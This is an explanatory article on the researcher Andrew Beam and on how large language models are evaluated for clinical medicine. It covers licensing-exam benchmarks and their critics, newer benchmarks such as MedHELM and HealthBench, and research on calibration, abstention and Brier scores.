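# Andrew Beam on evaluating large language models in clinical medicine

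## Andrew Beam's work and his position in outline

Andrew Beam is a machine-learning researcher who works on medicine and biology. He is chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for scientific research, and has a faculty post in epidemiology at Harvard. He also helped found *NEJM AI*, a journal of medical artificial intelligence from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For about a decade he has studied, on and off, how to tell whether a computer is good at medicine. This became a practical problem with the arrival of large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. They can answer questions and hold conversations, and doctors and patients now consult them about symptoms and treatment.

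Beam is "a longtime AI optimist", according to the home page of *NEJM AI Grand Rounds*, the NEJM Group podcast he co-hosts. He demands better testing as someone who expected the technology to succeed and said so well before most doctors took the idea seriously.

### Training and academic work

Beam described his career in July 2025 on the NEJM AI Grand Rounds episode *Can AI Accelerate Science?* It was a friendly interview by his co-host Arjun Manrai, whom he has known since both were postdocs. As an undergraduate at North Carolina State University, Beam expected to become a network engineer or a chip designer. A course in AI changed his mind, and in 2006 or 2007 its professor advised him to learn probability theory and reasoning under uncertainty. He stayed on for a master's degree in statistics and a doctorate in bioinformatics.

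Beam's doctorate was on Bayesian neural networks for genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many people for variants linked to a disease. An ordinary neural network stores a single number for the strength of each connection, while a Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution over the values that the data leave plausible. Its predictions therefore come with a spread, which should be wide where data are scarce. Beam had to write much of the code by hand, including the calculus for training, because the software that now automates this did not yet exist.

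In 2014 Beam moved to Harvard as a postdoc with Isaac Kohane, a specialist in biomedical informatics who later became the first editor-in-chief of *NEJM AI*. On his first day, Beam asked for more graphics processors. Kohane, who had trained neural networks in 2000, asked what had changed since then, and Beam said computing power. During this period Beam tried to build a network that could pass the US medical licensing exam. In 2017 he proposed using the first part of that exam as a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing models with each other or with people.

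Beam opened his own laboratory at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health on July 1, 2019. He chose the epidemiology department for its strength in causal inference, the study of how to distinguish what causes an outcome from what merely occurs alongside it. The group's applied work was mostly on pregnancy and newborn babies. His wife, Kristyn, is a neonatologist and a frequent collaborator.

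One project from this work shows a lot about what he accepts as medical evidence. It concerned 17-OHPC, a hormone drug that doctors gave to women at risk of a second preterm birth. In 2011 a manufacturer began selling it under the brand name Makena. Using insurance records, Beam and his co-authors found that the branded drug cost an average of about $11,000 per pregnancy, compared with about $200 for the version that pharmacies mixed themselves. They found essentially no difference in outcomes.

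They then asked whether the drug worked at all. The best way to find out is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns patients or clinicians by chance to use a treatment or tool or to go without it, then compares outcomes. Chance assignment makes the groups alike in everything else, apart from luck. The manufacturer was already running such a trial to keep the drug's approval. Beam's group applied the trial's entry criteria and design to past insurance records, a method known as target trial emulation, and found essentially no evidence of benefit. The real trial was also negative. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew the drug's approval and, by Beam's account, cited the group's paper as a key piece of evidence.

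Beam first planned to use an insurance database covering 40 million Americans over eight years to predict nearly everything. He spent about a year learning which questions its records could be used to answer. The same caution is useful with LLMs, since a large set of exam questions can measure one ability very precisely without measuring whether patients get better.

*NEJM AI* grew out of a similar concern. In Harvard University's March 2023 article *New journal, podcast take a closer look at artificial intelligence in medicine*, Beam explained that he, Kohane and Manrai wanted a place to "kick the tires" and find out when medical AI is safe to use, because mistakes in medicine have more serious consequences than mistakes elsewhere. He also warned that models learn biases from internet text, and that hospitals could apply those biases at scale to people whom the health system already serves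 badly. In NEJM Group's *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine*, Charlotte Haug, the journal's executive editor, said that AI tools should meet the same bar for evidence as any other clinical intervention.

### Lila, Generate and his present roles

Before his laboratory opened, Beam put off the Harvard job for a year to become founding head of machine learning at the company now called Generate:Biomedicines, which uses AI to design protein drugs. He stayed on part-time for four more years. His company biography at Lila Sciences, *Andrew Beam, PhD*, lists him as a co-founder of Generate. Both Generate and Lila came out of Flagship Pioneering, a venture firm that starts its own companies.

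During paternity leave in early 2024, Beam concluded that he could no longer do the AI research he cared about with a university's resources. He told Manrai that AI had always been his main interest and that health care was the "sandbox" in which he pursued it. That August, in a post that OncoDaily's *Andrew Beam is starting a new role as Chief Technology Officer* (2024) reprinted, he announced that he had started as chief technology officer of a Flagship company. The company was Lila, which was still operating in secret. Lila pairs AI models with robotic laboratories, so that a model can propose an experiment, robots can run it, and the model can learn from the result.

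In late 2026 he was still at Lila. In July 2025 he said he was on leave from Harvard. His rank there is unclear, because Lila lists him as an associate professor, while his Harvard Medical School profile listed him as an assistant professor in April 2026. That profile also names him as deputy editor of *NEJM AI*. The podcast still lists him as co-host and published an episode as recently as October 2026.

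Generate raised $400 million in its initial public offering in February 2026, at a market value of about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Flagship-Backed Generate Biomedicines Raises $400 Million in IPO* (2026). Lila had raised $550 million by October 2025, according to its announcement, *Announcing the close of our Series A*. Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that in June 2026 Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion more, at a valuation of about $8.5 billion before the new money. On December 1, 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a program that pairs its researchers with Lila's AI and laboratories, according to Newsroom America. Founding staff and senior executives at companies like these usually hold shares, though Lila's biography of Beam gives no figure for either firm.

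His ties to the two companies should probably color a reading of his views on medical LLMs only somewhat. Neither company's main business is selling chatbots to hospitals, so his income does not depend directly on how well a clinical model scores. But in the 2025 interview he argued that models trained on existing text are running into limits, and that only new experiments can settle many scientific questions. That may well be right, and it is also the argument for investing in Lila. The podcast has commercial ties too, since the sponsors of that episode included Microsoft and Viz.ai, which both develop medical AI.

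### Diagnosis as a probability

Beam traces his interest in medicine to an illness in sixth grade. He came home from space camp with a barking cough, and one night he coughed until he could not breathe and then vomited. The emergency room staff had no idea what was wrong. The next day he had another coughing fit in front of his pediatrician, who diagnosed a sinus infection.

His mother did not believe it. Several days later she woke in the night and remembered a car trip from her childhood, when her own mother, who had whooping cough, had coughed the same way and vomited at the side of the road. She phoned the pediatrician's office and learned that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had just called about a few cases elsewhere in the county. Beam did have whooping cough, and by his account it was a textbook case. The pediatrician had never seen one, because vaccination had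 made the disease rare.

Beam draws from this a view of what diagnosis is. The doctor's task is to estimate a conditional probability, the probability that a patient has a disease given the symptoms. In his own case, he says, the figure for whooping cough would have been close to one, and the pediatrician missed it through recency bias, the habit of judging by what one has seen lately. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for such problems, shows where the error came in:

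P(disease | symptoms) = P(symptoms | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(symptoms)

The first term on the right is how often the disease produces these symptoms, which a doctor can look up in a textbook. The second is how common the disease is before anyone looks at the patient, and it can change the answer greatly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 of every 1,000 children with whooping cough have fits like Beam's, that one in 1,000 children with a sinus infection does, and that sinus infections are 200 times as common as whooping cough. For every 1,000 children with whooping cough, 800 of whom have such fits, there are then 200,000 with sinus infections, 200 of whom have them. A child with these fits therefore has an 80% chance of having whooping cough. A doctor who believes whooping cough is a hundred times rarer will put the chance at about 4% from the same symptoms. In an outbreak that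 makes it ten times more common, the chance is about 98%.

So "close to one" holds only if the doctor starts with a sensible estimate of how common the disease is, and in this story the best information about that came from the CDC's telephone call. A model given only the child's symptoms would have lacked that information too.

The networks that Beam built as a postdoc took in a case one word at a time and displayed the probability of each diagnosis as it changed. One of his favorite demonstrations used the case of a one-year-old who had had a fever for four days. Several diagnoses remained plausible until the words "strawberry tongue" appeared. The probability of Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels in young children, then rose far above the rest. He also tested these early models on whooping cough, and he recalls that even small ones could diagnose it correctly.

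By about 2010, while still a graduate student, Beam had decided that computers would eventually diagnose better than people. He reasoned that if thinking is a physical process, a machine can reproduce it, and that machines do not get tired, can read the whole internet and forget nothing. He did not claim to know when this would happen. He told his wife's medical-school friends this at parties, which by his own account made him very unpopular.

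The whooping cough story is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because it is one family's memory of one doctor, and a program trained on textbooks ought to catch a textbook case. Patients who describe half of their symptoms, or leave out the most important one, are harder to diagnose. However, Beam told Manrai in 2025 that he considered the problem largely solved, even when the symptoms are incomplete or the model has to ask the patient about them.

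Research partly supports his position. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, brings together recent randomized trials and physician-graded comparisons suggesting that leading LLMs can match or outperform clinicians on selected diagnostic and care-planning tasks. However, most of the studies used simulated cases, and the comment concludes that they do not establish safety or effectiveness with real patients.

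The usual form of simulated case is the vignette, a short written patient case with an agreed correct answer. An examiner could describe Beam's illness in a five-line vignette, but would have to decide beforehand which details mattered. Scoring a vignette also requires a reference standard, the answer that the scorers treat as correct. The correct answer for Beam's cough is whooping cough, but a researcher who took the reference standard from the pediatrician's notes on the day of the visit would have found "sinus infection" and marked a correct model wrong. Doctors also have to triage, or decide how urgently a patient needs care, before they name the disease, because a child who cannot breathe needs help at once, whatever the cause.

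### His position on testing

Beam does not think skill at diagnosis is enough. When Manrai asked him for the biggest barrier to using LLMs in frontline care, he named reliability, including models' tendency to make things up. He added that they were still only a partial substitute for a person, since they could not, for example, phone someone. He expected much of that second gap to close once models could use a mouse and keyboard dependably, which he guessed was about a year away. He makes three main claims about how to test such models.

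- Exams are a useful test of a medical model but an insufficient one. Beam describes the first licensing exam as "necessary but not sufficient" for being a doctor.
- A medical model should convey how uncertain it is. Beam and co-authors have made this case in their research, and it depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.
- The decisive question is whether patients benefit, and the people who answer it should have no stake in the result. Beam would give the work to academics, because he sees perverse incentives outside the universities.

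## Licensing exams as a benchmark: the case for and against

### The 2017 proposal

In *Deep Learning For Medical Knowledge Extraction From Unstructured Biomedical Text*, a talk at Nvidia's GTC conference on May 10, 2017, Beam asked how to measure AI's progress at general diagnosis, leaving aside medical imaging. He thought the obvious method, comparing the computer with doctors, was harder to set up fairly than it seems.

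Doctors often disagree about what a patient has, and even about which diagnoses to consider, so anyone building a reference standard for a few thousand real patients will have to choose between conflicting opinions in many cases. Researchers also often give their models a different job from the one doctors do. A typical model of the time predicted which diagnoses would later appear in a patient's record, and its makers scored it on the probabilities it produced. Doctors work out what is wrong now and how urgent it is, and they do not give calibrated probabilities, so scoring them against a model this way would test them on something they never practice.

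Beam saw further problems with medical records, because they document what the health system did and reflect the disease only indirectly. For example, an order for a whooping cough test means a doctor already suspected whooping cough, so a model that predicts the disease from that record is partly relying on the doctor's judgment. Beam considered this kind of leakage inevitable. He also asked whether a system trained on one hospital's records would work at another.

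He therefore proposed three properties that a good benchmark should have:

- Clarity: each question has an unambiguous correct answer.
- Portability: researchers can easily compare results across health systems and patient populations.
- Comparability: figures exist for how well people do.

Beam said he wanted a task that doctors actually do and that also has these properties. He proposed the first licensing exam, USMLE Step 1, a multiple-choice test of basic biomedical knowledge that students took after their second year of medical school, following months of study. Its questions have right and wrong answers and are potentially free of the mess in hospital records, and about 25,000 medical students a year supplied human scores. He also thought it was hard enough to require new methods. On NEJM AI Grand Rounds in 2025, he added in hindsight that exactly the right kind of training data existed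 for it.

Step 1 meets the three criteria well but fits the goal poorly. Doctors take it once, as students, and they don't choose from five listed answers when they treat patients. Beam came close to admitting this in his slides, where the only drawback he listed was "Unclear road to clinical tool".

He also describes Step 1 in the slides as necessary but not sufficient. A student who fails it cannot proceed along that route to a license, while a student who passes still has two more exams and years of supervised training ahead. By the same reasoning, a failing score should count heavily against a medical model, but a passing score should count only a little in its favor. A pass should probably count for less than it does with a student, who has usually also learned to talk to people and notice when someone looks ill. The exam does not test those abilities, and nobody can assume that a model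 has them.

### Beam's own attempt at the exam

Beam's wife had recently passed Step 1 when he began, and he jokes that he couldn't think of anything else to have the computer do. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, partly funded the work.

The team collected 4.3 million journal articles, 50,000 pages of reference material, 15,000 flash cards, dozens of books and about 10,000 questions in the style of Step 1. Beam estimated that a network learning to go directly from question to answer needed between 100,000 and a million questions, so the team generated more. A program searched the text for phrases that named a medical concept, removed each one and used the surrounding sentences as a fill-in-the-blank question. One question described notched ribs, high blood pressure in the arms and weak pulses in the legs, and the missing phrase was "postductal coarctation", a narrowing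 of the aorta. The method yielded about a billion potential questions, and the team planned to keep only those that most resembled real ones. The network converted the question and a candidate answer into lists of numbers, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

In *One Giant Step*, an article in Harvard Medical School's magazine, Pesheva and Menting (2019) called the system a "proto-med student". Beam told them that he started it on basic science textbooks, then moved on to research papers and test-preparation material, because without a foundation the practice questions were effectively random to it. By then he was more hopeful about developing a clinical tool. He thought a system that could answer general medical questions might support doctors, or perhaps patients, in places with little health care. The magazine corrected its first version of the article, which had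 said that the algorithm would take the next year's exam. Live questions were not available for such research, so the team would use old ones and others from test-preparation companies.

The models answered about 40% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Beam believes this was one of the strongest results at the time. Much larger models that weren't built for medicine then surpassed it. In the 2023 Harvard Gazette article *These doctors aren't sweating AI — yet*, Beam said that five or six models had suddenly started scoring 80% or higher the year before.

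Beam says his project got "bitter lessoned", a reference to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods using more computing power end up beating systems that people design around expert knowledge. Beam had thought he was working on a fairly general problem, but predicting the next word of any text turned out to be more general, and models trained to do it could answer exam questions as a by-product. He has since advised working on the most general form of a problem.

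This also made passing the exam weaker evidence of progress toward a clinical tool. In 2017, one could reasonably assume that a program able to pass Step 1 had been built by people who had thought hard about medicine, but after GPT-3 and GPT-4 a pass no longer implied this.

### From the licensing exam to specialist boards

After ChatGPT passed the general exam, Beam wanted to know how it would do on the harder exams specialists take. He and his co-authors chose neonatal-perinatal medicine, the care of babies just before and after birth. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a practice test for the board exam, and Kristyn Beam and two other neonatologists graded the answers. The study appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in July 2023.

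ChatGPT answered 46% of the questions correctly. Its worst subject was gastroenterology, at 37.5%, and its best was ethics, at 78.5%. It did better on basic recall and clinical reasoning than on questions that required several steps of logic. Kristyn Beam admitted that she had been rooting against it.

Beam attributed the mistakes to the way a language model predicts likely text, which is wrong when most people online answer a hard question wrongly. Asking the model to answer as an expert could help. He did not expect such problems to last, because none was a problem of fundamental theory. He also warned that results depend on the model version, and that most people would use the free one, which was less accurate than GPT-4.

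The group then compared ChatGPT-4 with ChatGPT 3.5 in *Assessment of the clinical knowledge of ChatGPT-4 in neonatal-perinatal medicine* (Sharma, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a two-page paper that both Beams co-wrote. Results from general pediatrics show how quickly models have improved. In February 2025, Mansoor, Ibrahim and Hamide gave three models the same 266 multiple-choice questions for *Performance of DeepSeek and GPT Models on Pediatric Board Preparation Questions* (2025). GPT-4 got 82.7% right, GPT-4.5 got 96.6% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got 98.1%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 46% on the neonatal exam, which covers a different specialty, but they do suggest that Beam was right to expect quick progress, at least on tests of this kind.

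Mansoor and colleagues compared these scores with the share of pediatricians who pass their boards on the first attempt, which is 80% to 89%. As they partly acknowledge, this is not very informative, because it compares a percentage of test-takers with a percentage of questions answered correctly. A pediatrician can apparently pass with about 70% of the questions right. Mansoor and colleagues also say that their results are not evidence of superior clinical competence.

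The best scores on MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on Steps 1 and 2 of the licensing exam, are now about 99%, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), a study in *Nature Medicine*. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, has announced a score of 100% on the USMLE. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative of real medicine if the tool had done badly.

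### Why critics want to drop exam benchmarks

The simplest objection is that scores are now too close to the maximum to show much difference between the best models. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4.5 by four questions out of 266, a gap that chance could easily produce. A hospital choosing between the two would learn almost nothing from that result. Beam's system scored 40% on the same kind of test in 2017, which left room to measure years of progress.

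High scores may also partly reflect memorization. If exam questions or close copies of them were in a model's training text, the score will overstate how well the model handles new questions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, audited 56 medical benchmarks and found that 49 did not adequately address this risk, which researchers call contamination. They blame a habit of choosing exam questions because the questions are easy to collect. Beam counted plentiful practice material in Step 1's favor, and it did help someone training a small network on a chosen set of texts, but it makes high scores harder to interpret for models that train on much of the internet.

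A deeper objection concerns what the exam measures. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark needs construct validity, meaning it must capture the real task it stands for, and that the field has picked licensing questions arbitrarily. Their co-author Travis Zack is now chief medical officer of OpenEvidence, the company with the perfect score. He was a guest on Beam's podcast in May 2026, where, according to NEJM Group, he stressed that good care depends on reasoning as well as correct answers.

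Deborah Raji, another of the co-authors, also led an editorial against exam benchmarks in Beam's own journal, *NEJM AI*. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, she said that choosing systems based on unrepresentative tests leads to "a lot of hubris". She would start by asking clinicians how the work is done and collecting real questions from pilot users.

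Beam already concedes much of this with the phrase "not sufficient." The phrase leaves open how much a buyer can learn about clinical work from an exam score, and there is now some evidence on that.

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, gathered 168 published studies that each tested at least three LLMs on a medical task. This gave them 702 results for 85 models on 195 tasks. They then looked up the same models' scores on standard benchmarks and estimated the missing ones statistically, including about 42% of the medical benchmark scores. For each task, they checked whether the models that ranked higher on a benchmark also ranked higher on the task. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

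MedQA predicted performance better than any of the other 14 benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.59. The figure varied a lot with the kind of work:

| Task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

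A model's exam rank predicts fairly well how it will do at naming a disease, but it is a poor guide to how well it will extract facts from a patient's notes. This roughly fits the description of exam performance as "necessary but not sufficient."

The true correlation with clinical work may well be weaker than 0.59. Kim and Yoon describe their data as real-world clinical performance, but 66% of the results came from multiple-choice questions, and many of the tasks were board exams or quizzes, which we would expect an exam score to predict. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with tasks drawn from board exams and 0.54 with those drawn from vignettes.

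A set of grade-school math problems also did almost as well as MedQA, at about 0.54. This suggests that much of what MedQA measures is general ability, with medical knowledge adding a little. Models with extra medical training did not do substantially better than general models of similar size. Both results fit Beam's lesson about general methods.

The individual figures are rough because the average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, the correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). The studies were also done before January 2025, while scores were more spread out. The leading models now score close to 99% on MedQA, so their order on it probably predicts even less.

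### What newer benchmarks measure, and what they give up

MedHELM, the subject of the *Nature Medicine* study, starts from a list of health care tasks. Its developers drafted the list and revised it with 29 clinicians, ending with 121 tasks in five groups: clinical decisions, note writing, communication with patients, research and administration. They then assembled 37 benchmarks, including MedQA, to cover the main areas. Several of the benchmarks are built from real patient records.

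They tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. All nine did worst or close to worst at administration, where they scored between 0.53 and 0.63 out of 1, and most did best at writing notes or communicating with patients. The benchmark also separated the models clearly, with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini each winning 66% of their head-to-head comparisons and Gemini 1.5 Pro winning 23%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the ranking now mainly shows that such a test can still tell models apart.

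Free-text answers have no single correct form, so MedHELM uses a jury of three LLMs to rate them for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. This suggests that the jury did about as well as another doctor would have. The developers present it as the jury beating the doctors, but 56 answers from two benchmarks are a small basis for that claim. The ratings also suggest that doctors do not agree very much, a point Beam had made in 2017.

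OpenAI's HealthBench tests LLMs on the kind of health conversation people have with a chatbot. In each of its 5,000 conversations, the model writes the next reply. More than 250 doctors helped write about 49,000 criteria for a good reply, such as a warning it should include, and another LLM scores the replies against them. In February 2026, when OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, discussed the benchmark on The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, scores on its hardest subset were still only about 40%, up from 0% for GPT-4o.

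MedHELM's developers argue that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious answers and misses the back-and-forth a doctor would want from an assistant. They also object that OpenAI tested mostly its own models.

Set against Beam's three criteria, the newer benchmarks look like this:

| | Step 1 questions | MedHELM | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | One correct option | Fixed answers for some tasks, an LLM jury for 13 of the 37 benchmarks | Doctors' criteria, which an LLM applies |
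| Portability | The same questions everywhere | 14 of the 37 datasets are private | Public, with the same conversations everywhere |
| Comparability | Scores from thousands of students a year | Human scores from separate studies, not directly comparable | Some comparison with doctors, but no yearly pool of test takers |

Both lose some clarity and much of the comparison with humans. MedHELM is also somewhat less portable, partly by design, because keeping datasets private protects patients and keeps the answers out of training data. Outside researchers can submit a model for testing but cannot inspect the private questions.

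These losses seem worth accepting. Step 1 could meet all three criteria because it left out the work that made them hard to meet, and a hospital needs to know whether a model can do that work. The exam is still useful as a quick first check, since a model that failed it today would be seriously flawed.

There is no record of whether Beam would accept the trade. The June 2026 episode of his podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds, was *OpenAI’s Karan Singal on HealthBench and the Future of Medical AI*, with Singhal as the guest. The episode notes describe Singhal's hope that the benchmark will help make these systems safer and more trustworthy, but do not include Beam's opinion of it.

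MedHELM's developers say they did not systematically test calibration, though they consider it crucial for clinical use. A model could therefore do well on all 37 benchmarks and still give its right and wrong answers with equal confidence. This gap bears directly on Beam's other work.

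## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

### The case for "I don't know"

In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued that a medical model should report how uncertain it is about each patient. When the uncertainty is high, they said, the model should abstain by declining to answer or passing the case to a person, much as a doctor who is unsure about an unusual case will often ask a colleague. They noted that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016, all of which read medical images, had no way to abstain, and that their developers had not reported calibration.

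Kompa and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about whether a patient has a disease, as when a model puts the risk of heart disease at 50%. The second is about how stable that predicted risk is. To illustrate the second kind, they trained the same simple model on 1,000 resampled versions of a heart disease dataset and compared its predictions for two patients. The average risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. They would gather more information about the patient with the larger standard deviation before making a decision.

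Some uncertainty comes from noisy measurements, and collecting more data will not remove it. Some comes from the model, which may have the wrong form or may have seen too few similar patients. Dataset shift adds more, because patients at a new hospital may differ from those in the training data. The paper surveys six main ways of putting a number on all this:

| Method | How it measures uncertainty | Main weakness |
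|---|---|---|
| Prediction interval | A formula gives a range, which widens for patients far from the training average | Its assumptions fail for complicated models |
| Conformal inference | Results on held-back cases set a cutoff for which answers to keep in a set | The guarantee is an average over patients |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The network repeats a prediction with random parts switched off | It only approximates a full Bayesian calculation |
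| Ensembling | Several networks learn from the same data, and their disagreement is the measure | Someone has to train and run every network |
| Bayesian neural network | Each connection has a range of plausible strengths | Exact calculation is impractical, and a common shortcut understates the uncertainty |
| Gaussian process | Predictions become less certain for patients unlike earlier ones | It copes badly with large datasets |

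Researchers have since applied conformal inference to LLMs. With multiple-choice questions, a researcher holds back some questions with known answers and records the probability the model gave each correct answer. Suppose that probability was at least 20% on nine questions out of ten. On a new question, the researcher keeps every option the model gives at least 20%, and the resulting set should contain the correct answer about 90% of the time. The more options in the set, the less confident the model is. The 90% guarantee is an average across questions, and Kompa and colleagues compare it to the average five-year survival rate for a cancer, which is less useful to a patient than a figure based on their own condition.

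An uncertainty estimate can be used to decide when a model should abstain, once someone has set the penalty for an error. In one scheme from the paper, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α, a number between 0 and 1, for an abstention. If the model has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so it should answer only when 1 − p is less than α. With α at 0.1, the model has to be more than 90% sure. In another scheme, someone chooses an acceptable error rate and looks for a confidence threshold that achieves it. If the model is overconfident, the first rule will fail without anyone noticing, because the model will answer questions it should have passed on.

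Doctors could attend first to patients for whom a model predicts sepsis with high confidence, and order more blood tests when its confidence is low. A model that locates organs on a scan should have very low confidence in its output for a patient whose organs are mirrored. When the model abstains, the doctor could still see its best guess. Kompa and colleagues expected doctors to trust such a model more over time, as they learned when to accept its predictions, but they did not test this.

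### Coverage and dataset shift

Another version of the abstract, which Google Research lists under Beam and Kompa (2021), describes the missing ability as "readily addressable today". The team's results later that year were less encouraging. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured coverage, which is how often a model's 95% interval contains the true value. They also measured the interval's width, because a model can always achieve full coverage with an interval too wide to be useful.

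They tested several of the methods above on nine number-prediction tasks and on standard image collections. They then rotated, moved or corrupted the images to imitate dataset shift. All the methods had very high coverage on unaltered images. As the distortion increased, the models generally gave larger sets of answers, but not large enough to keep coverage from falling. The first paper had recommended dropout and ensembling as easy to add and good on unfamiliar data. Ensembling did perform best on the harder images, but both methods gave intervals that were too narrow on the number-prediction tasks.

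Kompa and colleagues concluded that the methods were "likely insufficient for use in high-stakes, real-world applications". Their images showed handwritten digits and everyday objects, so the exact figures don't apply to medicine. Medical models probably have the same problem, though, since a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere also gives it unfamiliar data.

Both papers predate medical LLMs, and most of the methods are hard to use with LLMs. A hospital that rents a commercial LLM cannot retrain it several times or switch off parts of it. Conformal sets need a fixed list of possible answers, so they suit exam questions but not conversations. Beam co-wrote a 2023 preprint on conformal prediction for LLMs that answer multiple-choice questions, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) cites it.

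### The GPT-3 study

Beam also supervised a study that measured the confidence of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released before ChatGPT, on patient cases. Levine, Tuwani and colleagues posted the results as a preprint, *The Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of the GPT-3 Artificial Intelligence Model*, in February 2023 and published the final version in *Lancet Digital Health* in 2024.

The researchers used 48 vignettes of under 50 words each, in language a sixth-grader could read. The conditions ranged from viral illness to heart attack, with 12 vignettes at each of four levels of urgency. Two of the researchers, both general internists, set the reference standard. Engineers at OpenAI confirmed that the vignettes were not in GPT-3's training data. The team compared GPT-3's answers with those of 21 primary care physicians, who worked without the internet, and 5,000 lay people, who could search it.

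GPT-3 was sensitive to the prompt, so the researchers asked it about each vignette 47 times, each time showing it a different solved vignette as an example. GPT-3's confidence in a diagnosis was the share of those 47 runs that produced it, so a diagnosis that appeared in 33 runs had a confidence of 70%. This measures how consistent the model's answers are, which someone who asks a chatbot only once will not see.

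| | GPT-3 | Physicians | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 88% | 96% | 54% |
| Correct triage | 71% | 91% | 74% |

GPT-3 was much closer to the physicians at naming the disease than at deciding how soon the patient needed care. Its diagnoses were also weakest in emergencies, where mistakes are most dangerous. In those cases, its top three diagnoses included the right one 75% of the time, compared with 94% for physicians.

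Correct triage here means distinguishing cases that need same-day care from those that can wait. The researchers merged the four levels into two for their main analysis because the physicians were inconsistent about which urgent cases were emergencies. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024) describe the published version's scoring the same way and report that GPT-3 scored 34 out of 48. Half of the vignettes were urgent, so guessing at random would have scored about 50%.

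### What the Brier scores show

Levine and colleagues summarized GPT-3's confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. GPT-3 scored 0.18 for diagnosis and 0.22 for triage, and the preprint described it as reasonably well calibrated on both.

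GPT-3's Brier score of 0.22 for triage does not by itself show that the model's confidence in its triage advice was useful. Suppose a model gets 71% of its answers right, as GPT-3 did, and states 71% confidence every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.71 × 0.29² + 0.29 × 0.71², or about 0.21, which is slightly better than GPT-3's, assuming GPT-3's score covers the same two-way outcome as the 71%. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, since nobody knows the 71% until after the test, and with 48 vignettes a gap of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

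The diagnosis score of 0.18 is more convincing. It is based on GPT-3's first choice, which Sorich and colleagues report was right on 31 of the 48 vignettes, or 65%. Always stating 65% confidence would have given a worse score, 0.23, which suggests that GPT-3 tended to be more consistent when it was right.

The preprint also states that a Brier score of 0 means perfect calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains why this is wrong. To score 0, a model must state 0% or 100% every time and never be mistaken, whereas a calibrated model that faces real uncertainty will always score above 0. The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as three imaginary models show. All three get 70% of their answers right:

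| Model's stated confidence | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| 90% on half the answers, of which 90% are right, and 50% on the rest, of which half are right | Yes | Partly | 0.17 |
| 60% on every right answer and 40% on every wrong one | No | Perfectly | 0.16 |

The third model has the best score and the worst calibration. It would be the most useful of the three once its users knew that an answer it gives with 60% confidence is certain to be right.

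Hoessly also warns that a score close to that of a constant guess doesn't prove that a model is bad. If GPT-3's true chance of being right had been about 71% on every triage question, giving that figure every time would have been the best possible estimate. Even then, a doctor could not have used its confidence to pick out the doubtful answers.

Much newer models show the same ambiguity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compares Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini Pro 3 on a group of rare mouth diseases. Their Brier scores for the top diagnosis were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109, but their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, was 0.25 for Claude and 0.08 for Gemini.

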